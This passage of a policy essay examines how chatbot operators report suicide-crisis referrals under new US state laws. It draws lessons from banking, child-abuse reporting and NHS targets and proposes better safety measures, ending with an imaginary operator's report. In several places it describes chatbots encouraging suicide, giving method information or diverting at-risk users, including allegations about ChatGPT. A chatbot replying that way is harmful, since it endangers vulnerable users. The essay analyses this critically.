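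The American evidence fits the model. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of money laundering stayed roughly flat. The agency that receives the reports also complained of "defensive filing", in which banks filed reports however weak their suspicions. But these are trends in a single country, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

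However, more pressure to report can also bring in useful information. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The model also predicts a gain in useful information when the pressure starts out low.

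California's law has the same lopsided penalties as the American banking rules, since an operator can be sued for missing a referral but not for making an unnecessary one. Referrals are also much cheaper than bank reports, which take a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours. In the model, the fine at which a bank starts reporting everything is proportional to the cost of filing, so if filing cost $1 instead of $100, that fine would drop from $1.7 million to about $17,000. A banner costs an operator almost nothing, but it annoys users, which may be the main thing that stops operators from showing banners to everyone.

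Takáts also applies the model to product warnings, which are a closer match for crisis referrals because they go to users, whereas bank reports go to investigators. A company that fears lawsuits over missing warnings may add so many that customers stop reading them. If operators did the same with crisis banners, their referral counts would rise as the banners became less useful.

### A clearinghouse that changed its unit

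American law requires online platforms that become aware of child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall of 43%.

Much of this fall came from a change in what counted as a report. In 2024 NCMEC began letting large platforms bundle related reports, so a meme shared by thousands of people could produce one report instead of thousands. Only Meta, historically the largest source of reports, used the feature. Souras (2025), NCMEC's chief legal officer, told a House subcommittee that the 20.5 million reports covered 29.2 million incidents. Bundling therefore accounts for about 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop in reports, assuming that a report in 2023 usually described one incident.

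Souras thought the most probable cause of the remaining fall was Facebook's encryption of private messages, which prevented Meta from detecting abuse in them. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss also each submitted at least 20% fewer reports, and NCMEC could not identify why. NCMEC did not believe that fewer crimes had occurred. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its totals show only the level of reporting, not how common the crimes are.

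NCMEC introduced bundling to save itself and the police from duplicate work. It could still convert the new total back into incidents because each bundled report listed every user and incident. A state could not do this with referral counts because it would have only the totals. For example, if the operator of System A, the more accurate of the two example systems, switched from counting messages to counting conversations, its count could fall from 17,200 to 5,000.

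An unclear category caused a different problem the next year. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports on which companies had ticked a box labeled "Generative AI", 380,000 of them from Amazon. *The New York Times* published the figure under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. But Amazon said that none of its reports involved AI-generated images, as Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* in January 2026. The company had been scanning its AI training data for copies of images already known to the authorities.

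Amazon had also deliberately set a low threshold for a match, which it said produced a high percentage of false positives. In 2024, Amazon and its subsidiaries made only 64,195 reports of any kind, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). For six months, the public mistook the result of one company's caution for a surge in a new crime. A chatbot operator that chose a low threshold for its crisis banner could produce a similar headline about suicidal users.

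### Hospitals that met their targets

From 2001 the British government published an annual star rating for each public health care organization in England, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers whose organizations did badly risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results.

Reported waiting times fell. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments dropped from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for planned admission to a hospital, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. None of those three used star ratings. The health policy writer Nicholas Timmins later concluded that there was "no doubt" the targets had worked, in a passage quoted by the London School of Economics.

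But some organizations met their targets without helping patients:

- A third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times so that they fell within the eight-minute target.
- Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until they were confident of seeing them within four hours.
- Others had to move emergency patients from trolleys to beds within 12 hours, so they put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
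- One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but in a survey only 77% of patients said they had. Bevan and Hood could not determine how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data.

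The eye clinic is the most worrying example for chatbots because the hospital improved what the government measured by letting something unmeasured get worse. An operator that concentrated on issuing referrals could similarly neglect the rest of the reply.

### How an operator could change its count

Operators can raise or lower a referral count in several ways, and those that change the count most don't always have the largest effect on users.

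| What the operator does | Count | Likely effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the hotline number under every reply and counts each one | Rises enormously | They see a permanent notice that they may learn to ignore |
| Repeats the banner after every worrying message | Rises | The same people see it again and again |
| Lowers the threshold for a banner | Rises | More people in danger see it, and so do more people who are not |
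| Counts once per conversation or per user | Falls | None |
| Refers only users who state a plan | Falls | People who only hint at suicide get no referral |
| Trains the chatbot to change the subject when a user sounds hopeless | Falls | People may lose the chance to talk about it or get help |

If a chatbot's one million users each sent 3,000 messages a year, a permanent footer with a crisis referral would appear three billion times. California's wording ties the count to what a user has expressed, so it may rule out counting the footer, but Oregon's wording is looser.

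Lowering the threshold has a smaller effect, but no statute prevents it. If System A's false-positive rate rose from 0.10% to 1% and the system found no more of the people at risk, it would refer about 11,300 people instead of 2,350.

Changing the subject is probably the most harmful option in the table. If the chatbot does this before a user expresses a suicidal thought, the operator has no duty to refer the user and so may not have broken the law. Regulators could also mistake the lower count of referrals for a sign that fewer users were in distress.

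### Do operators want a high number or a low one?

Lawsuits give operators a reason to issue more referrals, which they can cite in their defense, as OpenAI did in the Raine case. In other areas, large technology companies already present high totals as a sign of diligence. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) wrote that it reports more to NCMEC than any of its peers because it invests in detection, not because its apps have a worse problem. According to the letter, NCMEC has made the same point about Meta's figures. But in a statement quoted in The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into 8 tech giants*, NCMEC also complained that many companies "regularly tout the number of reports" without disclosing that millions of those reports lack basic information.

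Publicity could instead push companies to lower their counts, since a headline about millions of suicide referrals would make a chatbot sound dangerous. A falling count can also be hard to interpret. When Facebook's reports to NCMEC dropped, an official at Britain's National Crime Agency said that children on the site had become "less safe", the NZ Herald reported. Facebook replied that grouping duplicate reports had contributed significantly to the fall.

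These pressures need not cancel out, because lawsuits concern whether a particular user received a referral, while headlines concern the total. An operator could protect itself against both by showing banners freely but counting them narrowly, for example once per conversation. This seems the most likely strategy for a large company with a well-known chatbot. The maker of a small companion app might prefer to count every banner in order to look responsible.

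The pressure from headlines will be weaker in California than in Oregon and Washington if California publishes only a pooled total.

### How far the comparison holds

None of the three state laws sets a target for the referral count or penalizes an operator for a high or low number. By comparison, English hospital managers could lose their jobs over their star ratings, and AmSouth Bank had to pay $50 million for failing to report suspicious activity. Chatbot operators therefore have much less reason to manipulate their figures, but weak pressure may also lead to little improvement. Reported waiting times generally didn't improve in the parts of the United Kingdom that had no star ratings.

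Companies' reports to NCMEC are the closest parallel, because companies have no target for the number they submit. The totals still misled people, mainly because companies and readers did not share a definition of what the totals counted. The same could happen with the first referral counts, even if every operator is honest.

Regulators will often find it hard to tell gaming from an honest difference in definition. In England, some ambulance services classed fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50%. The definition was unclear, so this could easily have happened without dishonesty. The spike in recorded response times at the eight-minute target is much harder to explain innocently. Referral counts have no target to cluster around, so they will not provide this kind of evidence of gaming.

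A regulator could instead check whether an operator counts differently for different audiences. For example, the total OpenAI gave in the Raine case included advice that would not count as a crisis referral in a state report. This can be legitimate, because a court and a state office ask different questions. But if an operator used a broad definition whenever a high number helped it and a narrow one otherwise, the regulator would have good reason to ask for its logs.

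### What other fields have done about it

**Changing penalties** is Takáts's main proposal. Lower fines would reduce the pressure to file defensively, and a fee for each report would make banks more selective. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so that banks would not lose money overall. Takáts saw some signs around 2005 that American authorities were easing the threat of fines, but the data end too early to show whether this helped. Both the United States and Europe have since moved from fixed reporting rules toward an approach based on risk, partly to discourage useless reports, according to dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*

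Clearer definitions have helped when both sides applied them. In September 2025 Meta began using a new category, developed with NCMEC, for less urgent reports of sexualized conversations, to keep them from going directly to police task forces. A coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway. Meta says that fixing the error in January 2026 cut the number of reports reaching the task forces by about 45%, excluding reports about abuse images. NCMEC is also redesigning its reporting system after the confusion over the "Generative AI" box, but it told Pfefferkorn that even a better form will depend on what companies choose to enter.

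Audits have been good at exposing errors. Auditors who spot-checked 41 English hospital organizations in 2002 found mistakes in at least one waiting-time indicator at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. There is less evidence that audits prevent gaming, because England never checked its data systematically. Bevan and Hood recommended regular audits, random visits, and some uncertainty about what inspectors would measure, which they expected to reduce gaming but not end it.

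*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) compared the number of reports that seven companies said they had sent to NCMEC with the number NCMEC said it had received. The two should differ by less than about 1%. Grimm also compared successive versions of the data that Meta and TikTok had published. About half of the organizations surveyed published reasonably accurate data, while the rest published nothing or published data with severe errors. Nobody could check an operator's count of crisis banners against a recipient's count, because only the operator knows how many it showed.

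**Feedback on individual reports** has the most encouraging record, though it took outside pressure. NCMEC notifies companies whose reports consistently lack useful information, and its *2025 CyberTipline Report* names 12 companies that, in more than half of their reports, left out the information needed to locate the offense. One was Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI.

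In April 2026, Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies that had submitted 81% of the previous year's reports. By August, NCMEC had told him that all eight had taken "substantive measures" and that more of their reports were now useful to the police, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. The inquiry probably wasn't the only cause, because NCMEC had already seen improvements from Amazon, Grindr and X.AI early in the year. Still, NCMEC's judgment is some evidence that the reports improved, because it reads them and had been the companies' main critic.

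NCMEC could tell the companies what was wrong because it had the individual reports. A state office that receives only a total from each chatbot operator has no individual reports to send back for correction.

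## Measures that would say more about safety

Regulators could ask operators for much more than a yearly total of crisis referrals. An operator could pull some figures from its logs in an afternoon, while others would require trials with millions of users and access to death records. The harder measures track more directly what happens to people in danger, but they cost more and intrude more on privacy. Having clinicians read a carefully chosen sample of conversations falls between these extremes and is probably the best value.

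### A count that readers can interpret

The easiest step is to publish the referral count with the information needed to interpret it. An operator would report how many different people it referred, how many referrals it showed in total, how many people it referred more than once, and how many people used the chatbot that year. It would also describe what triggers a referral and give the date of any change to that rule.

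Operators probably have nearly all of this in their logs already. Counting people raises a privacy problem, because the operator must keep a record linking each account to a suspected crisis until it finishes the year's count. Users could also learn from a published threshold how to stay under it, so an operator might publish the general rule and send the exact threshold only to the regulator. The number of users is the easiest figure to manipulate, since an operator could include dormant accounts to make its referral rate look low. Counting only people who sent at least one message that year would prevent this.

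California's law limits the report to the items it lists, so the state would have to amend the law before operators could include these figures. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has no such limit, so operators could voluntarily add them to their Oregon reports.

Oregon also imposes a duty on operators that would produce a useful number if they had to report on it. When a user keeps expressing suicidal or self-harm ideation after a referral, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention", which the operator must design using clinical best practices and expertise. Operators therefore need some way to recognize these users. But the annual report covers only the number of referrals and the details of the protocol, so it will not show how many users kept expressing such thoughts or how many of them received more than another referral. The law firm Miller Nash points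 out that the law leaves enforcement to private lawsuits, so no state agency is likely to ask for this information.

### Clinicians reading a sample of conversations

To estimate precision and sensitivity, someone has to read conversations and judge who was at risk.

Precision is the easier of the two to estimate. Suppose clinicians review 400 of the 2,350 people referred by System A, the more accurate example system, and 400 of those referred by System B. They should find that about 57% of the first group and 19% of the second were at risk, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Even 100 reviews for each system would distinguish the two.

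Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed users are scattered among nearly a million others. System A misses 150 people, so a random sample of 10,000 users it did not refer would contain an average of 1.5 of them. More than a fifth of such samples would contain none, and the operator could then report that reviewers had found no missed cases.

The solution is to sample most heavily where missed cases are most likely. Suppose a second, much more sensitive AI screen picks out 20,000 uncertain cases among the users who got no referral, and these include 80% of the people the system missed. Clinicians then review 5,000 of those cases and 5,000 of the remaining users.

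| Missed users that reviewers would expect to find | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 10,000 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Weighted sample of 10,000 | about 30 | about 210 |

If reviewers find 30 missed users in a quarter of the uncertain cases, they can estimate that there are 120 in all of them. The estimate is much less certain for the remaining 980,000 or so users. Even if reviewers check 5,000 of them and find no missed cases, a standard statistical rule of thumb says the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, or almost 590 more missed users. The sensitivity ranges are therefore wide but do not overlap, at about 66% to 92% for System A and about 24% to 35% for System B.

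The second screen should not come from the same classifier. A poor classifier may score the people it misses so low that looking just below its threshold would not find them.

If each review took ten minutes and a clinician cost $100 an hour, the 10,400 reviews for one system would cost about $170,000, or 17 cents per user. Ten minutes is realistic only if software first selects the relevant messages from a person's year of conversations. The loss of privacy would be considerable, because strangers would read the private messages of thousands of people, most of whom were never in danger. Removing names helps, though people often identify themselves by what they describe.

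An operator could game the result by choosing which conversations the clinicians see or by hiring lenient reviewers, so an outside auditor should draw the sample. Even honest reviewers will disagree. In K-Bench, clinicians disagreed about the severity of risk in a third of the comparisons. Two reviewers should therefore read at least some of the same cases.

Transcripts also have limits as evidence. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues warn that clinicians cannot reliably read a person's mental state from text, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Sensitivity measured from transcripts is therefore only the share of risk visible in the text that the system catches.

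### California's proposal for human review

A California bill from 2026, AB 1988, would have required people to read some of these conversations as they happened. It concerned "credible crisis expressions", statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026) describes the steps:

1. After the first such expression, the chatbot shows the user crisis resources and warns that a second one within 72 hours will pause the conversation.
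2. After the second, the chatbot stops replying.
3. A human moderator reads the expressions in context, decides what to do under the operator's published policy, and records the reason.

According to the bill's text on GovBuddy, operators would have had to report, from 2028, every credible crisis expression they detected, the length and conditions of each pause, and how they responded. This would have restored something like the count of detections that the legislature dropped from SB 243. The moderators' decisions could also have provided a rough estimate of the share of users who triggered a pause and were actually in crisis, but no information about the users the system missed.

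The bill had little visible opposition, and two Assembly committees approved it 14–0 and 16–0. In *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Appropriations expected negligible costs for the Department of Public Health, which suggests the state could receive a richer report without spending much more. After the bill passed the Assembly, however, its author, Gail Pellerin, canceled three Senate committee hearings in June 2026, the last marked as final. The legislature is now moving to a new session, so the bill has almost certainly died.

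The report would have been better than a bare count, but the pause has serious problems. The April text set no time limit for the moderator, so a distressed user could have waited for hours. Users who are warned that the conversation will stop if they mention suicide again also seem likely to learn not to mention it. The operator would then detect fewer crisis expressions and might appear to have safer users.

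### Harmful replies after a user is at risk

A chatbot can refer every user at risk to crisis services and still do harm in its next reply. The Raine family alleges something similar about ChatGPT. A direct measure would be the share of conversations with signs of risk in which the chatbot later encouraged suicide, gave information that could help the user attempt it, or discouraged the user from seeking help.

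Counting harmful replies takes little extra work once clinicians are already reading a sample of conversations. If they read 300 conversations with users at risk and find no harmful reply, the true rate is probably below 1%. Part of the definition of a harmful reply already exists in law. The text of Adam's Law in GovBuddy requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves or discouraging them from sharing safety concerns with a suitable adult.

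Morrin and colleagues would score the whole dialogue, including when the chatbot first offered help and whether it kept doing so. They argue that risk often builds over a long exchange, so grading only the last message can miss when things went wrong. A yearly report could give, for example, the typical number of messages between the first sign of risk and the chatbot's first attempt to help.

An operator could cut its rate of harmful replies to nearly zero by making the chatbot stop talking whenever suicide comes up. Morrin and colleagues compare this to a psychotherapist walking out of the room. The report should therefore also include the share of conversations that the chatbot ended or diverted after the user showed signs of risk.

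### Outside tests of the public app

Tests with simulated users don't expose anyone's messages, are cheap enough for small operators, and allow comparisons between companies. Their main weakness as a regulatory tool is that companies can prepare for them. Morrin and colleagues note that a fixed set of prompts loses its value once developers train their models on it, another example of Goodhart's law.

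A tester could act as a mystery shopper, using ordinary accounts on the finished app. The tester could keep some scenarios secret and replace them each year. The test should include users who are not at risk, because otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by referring everyone.

AI companies seem open to a common test, at least in principle. In March 2026 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and research groups, held a workshop on suicide prevention with more than 50 people, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, report broad agreement that it is not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics, and that a shared benchmark should be a near-term priority. The workshop's rules barred attributing remarks to individuals or organizations without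 consent, so it isn't clear which companies would accept such a test.

*Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a Stanford policy brief by four researchers, recommends that governments require benchmarks that draw on clinical expertise, designated independent evaluators, reporting of test results, and access to models for outside auditors.

Audits can reveal more than tests because auditors see the operator's records as well as the chatbot's replies. AVERI's Frontier AI Auditing framework defines four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, it calls for deep access and continuous monitoring, and includes suicide among the social harms an audit should cover. Even a basic audit of referral counts could confirm that an operator had followed its own definition and had not changed its threshold without disclosing the change.

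Adam's Law will require audits of chatbots that admit children, but operators have until January 1, 2029 for the first one. They must then repeat the audit every two years. The auditor must describe the tests of how well the operator's safeguards work. The public will get only a high-level summary. The attorney general will get a longer summary but can request the full report only for cause.

### Clicks, contacts and handoffs

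Taps on a hotline link are easy to log, but a chatbot operator can easily inflate the count with a larger button or a page that offers few other ways out. Completed contacts are more informative, but counting them requires the crisis service's cooperation. For example, the service could give each operator its own link and report back only a total.

Counting completed contacts alone would still not separate Systems A and B. If people referred by mistake make contact as often as people at risk, as the Koko trial suggests, an uptake of 10% would give both systems 235 contacts. About 135 of System A's would come from people at risk, compared with 45 of System B's. The crisis service would therefore need to report how many contacts came from people its counselors judged to be at risk of suicide. Counselors should ask about suicidal thoughts anyway, so this would require no extra conversation,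 but callers might object if they learned that the service was sending even totals back to a technology company.

Operators could report how many warm handoffs they offered, how many users accepted and how many reached a person. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected users at risk of suicide directly to human support. Participants in the workshop called the warm handoff a core design problem that remains largely unsolved. Adam's Law may encourage operators to work on this problem, because a direct connection to a helpline is one of the two responses the law allows when a child is in credible and imminent danger.

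A low number of handoffs would not necessarily reflect badly on the operator. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* points out that some users would rather talk to AI than be handed to a human. An operator that pushed these users into a call could raise its handoff count but lose their trust.

### Asking users afterward

Only the user knows whether a referral helped. An operator could ask users for permission to follow up, then ask them a week later whether they had talked to anyone and how they were doing. Morrin and colleagues recommend tracking whether people engaged with support, as crisis services do. They also suggest inviting users to donate their transcripts and, ideally, linking these to health records that show hospital admissions and self-harm. This linking would be easier in countries with national health registers, such as Denmark.

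Follow-up surveys need hundreds of people rather than millions. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of users who had talked to someone would take about 390 responses per group. At the Koko trial's 41% response rate, the operator would have to invite about 950 people per group. It would also need staff to respond to anyone who reported being in immediate danger.

People who answer the survey may differ from those who don't, and an operator could exploit this by inviting only users who had rated the chatbot well. The survey also leaves out everyone the system failed to refer, unless researchers invite some users who did not get a referral.

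Few users would want the company that runs their chatbot to also hold their medical records. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop proposed a trusted third party that could hold sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers. Morrin and colleagues list the protections this would need, including anonymization, separate storage of identifying details and strict limits on access. A neutral data holder would also make the measures harder to game, because the operator could no longer decide which researchers see the data. But it would concentrate a lot of intimate information in one place, and a single breach could expose users of many apps.

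### Reports of serious incidents

Some serious failures are too rare to show up in a sample. Under Adam's Law, if an operator knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Operators must also let outsiders report child-safety incidents to them, and the attorney general must set up a channel for consumer complaints by January 1, 2028.

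None of these provisions requires an operator to report an incident to the state or publish how many it knows of. A June 2026 version of the bill would at least have let people read other reports that outsiders had made to an operator, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The final law does not. The incident provisions also don't cover adults, so they would not have applied to Zane Shamblin or Sophie Rottenberg.

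A stronger rule would require operators to send a confidential report to a state office whenever they learn that a user of any age has died by suicide or made a serious attempt after discussing it with the chatbot. Reviewers could then read what happened and tell the operator what to fix, much as NCMEC did with technology companies. The rule would cost little, but the few people involved would lose a lot of privacy, and families should have a say in who reads the conversations.

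The number of incidents would be a poor measure of safety, for the same reason as the number of lawsuits. If an app had a million users, about 140 of them would die by suicide each year at roughly the American rate of 14 per 100,000 people, and the operator might hear of one or two. An operator could also keep the number low by not looking for deaths, because its duty begins when it knows about one. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases too, which would give regulators a source that operators don't control.

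### Attempts and deaths

The ideal measure would be whether fewer people attempt suicide or die because of how the chatbot responds. To find out, an operator would assign users at random to two versions of the chatbot, both of which experts considered reasonable, and learn what happened to everyone. For rare events, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

people per group = 7.85 × (first rate + second rate) / (first rate − second rate)²

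The 7.85 comes from the usual standards of a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. If a better chatbot lowered the suicide rate by 20%, from 14 to 11.2 per 100,000 a year, the calculation would be:

7.85 × 0.000252 / 0.000028² ≈ 2.5 million

The trial would need five million users for a year, with about 350 deaths expected in one group and 280 in the other. Only the largest operators have enough users. They would also have to match accounts to death records, which requires knowing users' real identities.

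Studying attempts among people already at risk would take far fewer participants. If 2% of them would otherwise attempt suicide and the better version prevented a fifth of those attempts, the trial would need about 17,000 people per group. At System A's rate of detection, a service would need about 26 million users to find that many. Preventing a fifth of attempts is also an optimistic assumption for a change in how a chatbot talks.

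Without randomization, a regulator should not rank operators by user deaths. An app for lonely adults will have more deaths than a homework helper even if it handles every crisis better. Such a ranking would also give operators a reason to ban users who mention suicide, since any later deaths among those users would not count against them.

### What operators object to

The technology industry has objected to most of these ideas, mainly while opposing the audits in Adam's Law. CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a coalition of trade groups, argues that audits need clear standards and that a product's effect on a child's emotions is too complex for such standards. It cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to commission regular independent audits. According to the letter, companies there have spent millions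 of dollars on a small pool of qualified auditors, and one audit begins as soon as another ends.

An auditor can do the ordinary work of checking whether a sample was random and whether the operator counted what it claims to have counted, though the letter is right that an auditor can't certify that a chatbot is good for people.

CalChamber warns that published risk assessments could become "fodder for litigation" and make companies less candid. This is the most serious of the objections, particularly for the rate of harmful replies, which plaintiffs' lawyers would quote. An operator that expects to be sued over its findings has a reason not to look for problems. Adam's Law addresses this by keeping full audit reports confidential, but that makes it hard for the public to compare products. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the rates and keep the transcripts and internal analysis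 confidential.

Privacy is a weaker objection, because most of the better measures are reported as a few percentages, and auditors can read the underlying conversations on the operator's premises without taking copies. Adam's Law explicitly allows operators to impose such restrictions.

Cost matters most for small firms. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that yearly risk assessments and audits would burden them disproportionately. The final law requires audits every two years, an interval that the advocacy group Oakland Privacy had suggested, and exempts operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue until 2032. That exemption probably covers most makers of dedicated companion apps, some of which may have weaker safeguards than the large companies. It would be better to have small firms report the inexpensive log data and undergo an outside test, which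 the state or an industry fund could pay for. Clinician review could wait until an app had enough users to make the results meaningful.

The state has costs too. In *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Senate Committee on Appropriations expected major yearly costs if the attorney general had to publish a report on the audits. The final law omits that duty.

TechNet also argued that the legislature should wait for evidence on whether SB 243 works before adding to it, but SB 243's own reports cannot provide that evidence. TechNet said the legislature had removed audits from SB 243 after "industry engagement" about their burdens. This is the clearest available account of why the audits were dropped, although TechNet has an interest in taking credit for their removal.

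The industry is not united. Lecher reported that OpenAI supported the final version of Adam's Law. According to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, the bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4. Companies may accept audits and outside tests more readily once they know the details and the limits on disclosure.

### A sample report

Fernway, an imaginary operator, runs a companion app with a million users. In January 2028 it replaces its classifier with a cheaper one and, without knowing it, switches from System A to System B. Its one-page report for 2028 might look like this, with 2027 for comparison.

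| Fernway's annual report | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| **People referred to a crisis service** | **2,350** | **2,350** |
| People who sent at least one message | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Referral banners shown, including repeats | 17,200 | 7,300 |
| What triggers a banner | Any sign of suicidal intent, including in fiction | Same rule, new classifier from January 4 |
| Referred users whom clinicians judged to be at risk | 230 of 400 reviewed (57%) | 77 of 400 reviewed (19%) |
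| Users at risk found among 10,000 who got no referral (weighted sample) | 30 | 210 |
| Estimated sensitivity | 66–92% | 24–35% |
| Reviewed users at risk who received a harmful reply | 5 of 260 (2%) | 6 of 287 (2%) |
| Outside test: simulated users at risk whom the app referred | 91 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| Outside test: simulated users not at risk whom the app referred | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Completed contacts with a crisis service | 235 | 235 |
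| Contacts that counselors judged to be at risk of suicide | 135 | 45 |
| Referred users who answered a follow-up and had talked to someone | 451 of 960 (47%) | 432 of 960 (45%) |
| Serious incidents known to the operator | 2 | 1 |

Under the current laws, Fernway would disclose only a count and its protocol. A count of people would be the same in both years, but a count of banners would fall by more than half, and a reader might conclude that fewer users were in distress.

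The clinicians' reviews and the outside test show that the app now misses most users at risk. The rate of harmful replies has barely changed, so the fault is probably in the classifier rather than the model that writes the replies. The follow-up survey looks almost normal because it reached only people who got a referral. The number of known incidents has fallen, but the numbers are too small for the drop to mean anything. A regulator with this page could ask Fernway to bring back the old classifier while it investigates, then use the next outside test to check whether the change had worked.
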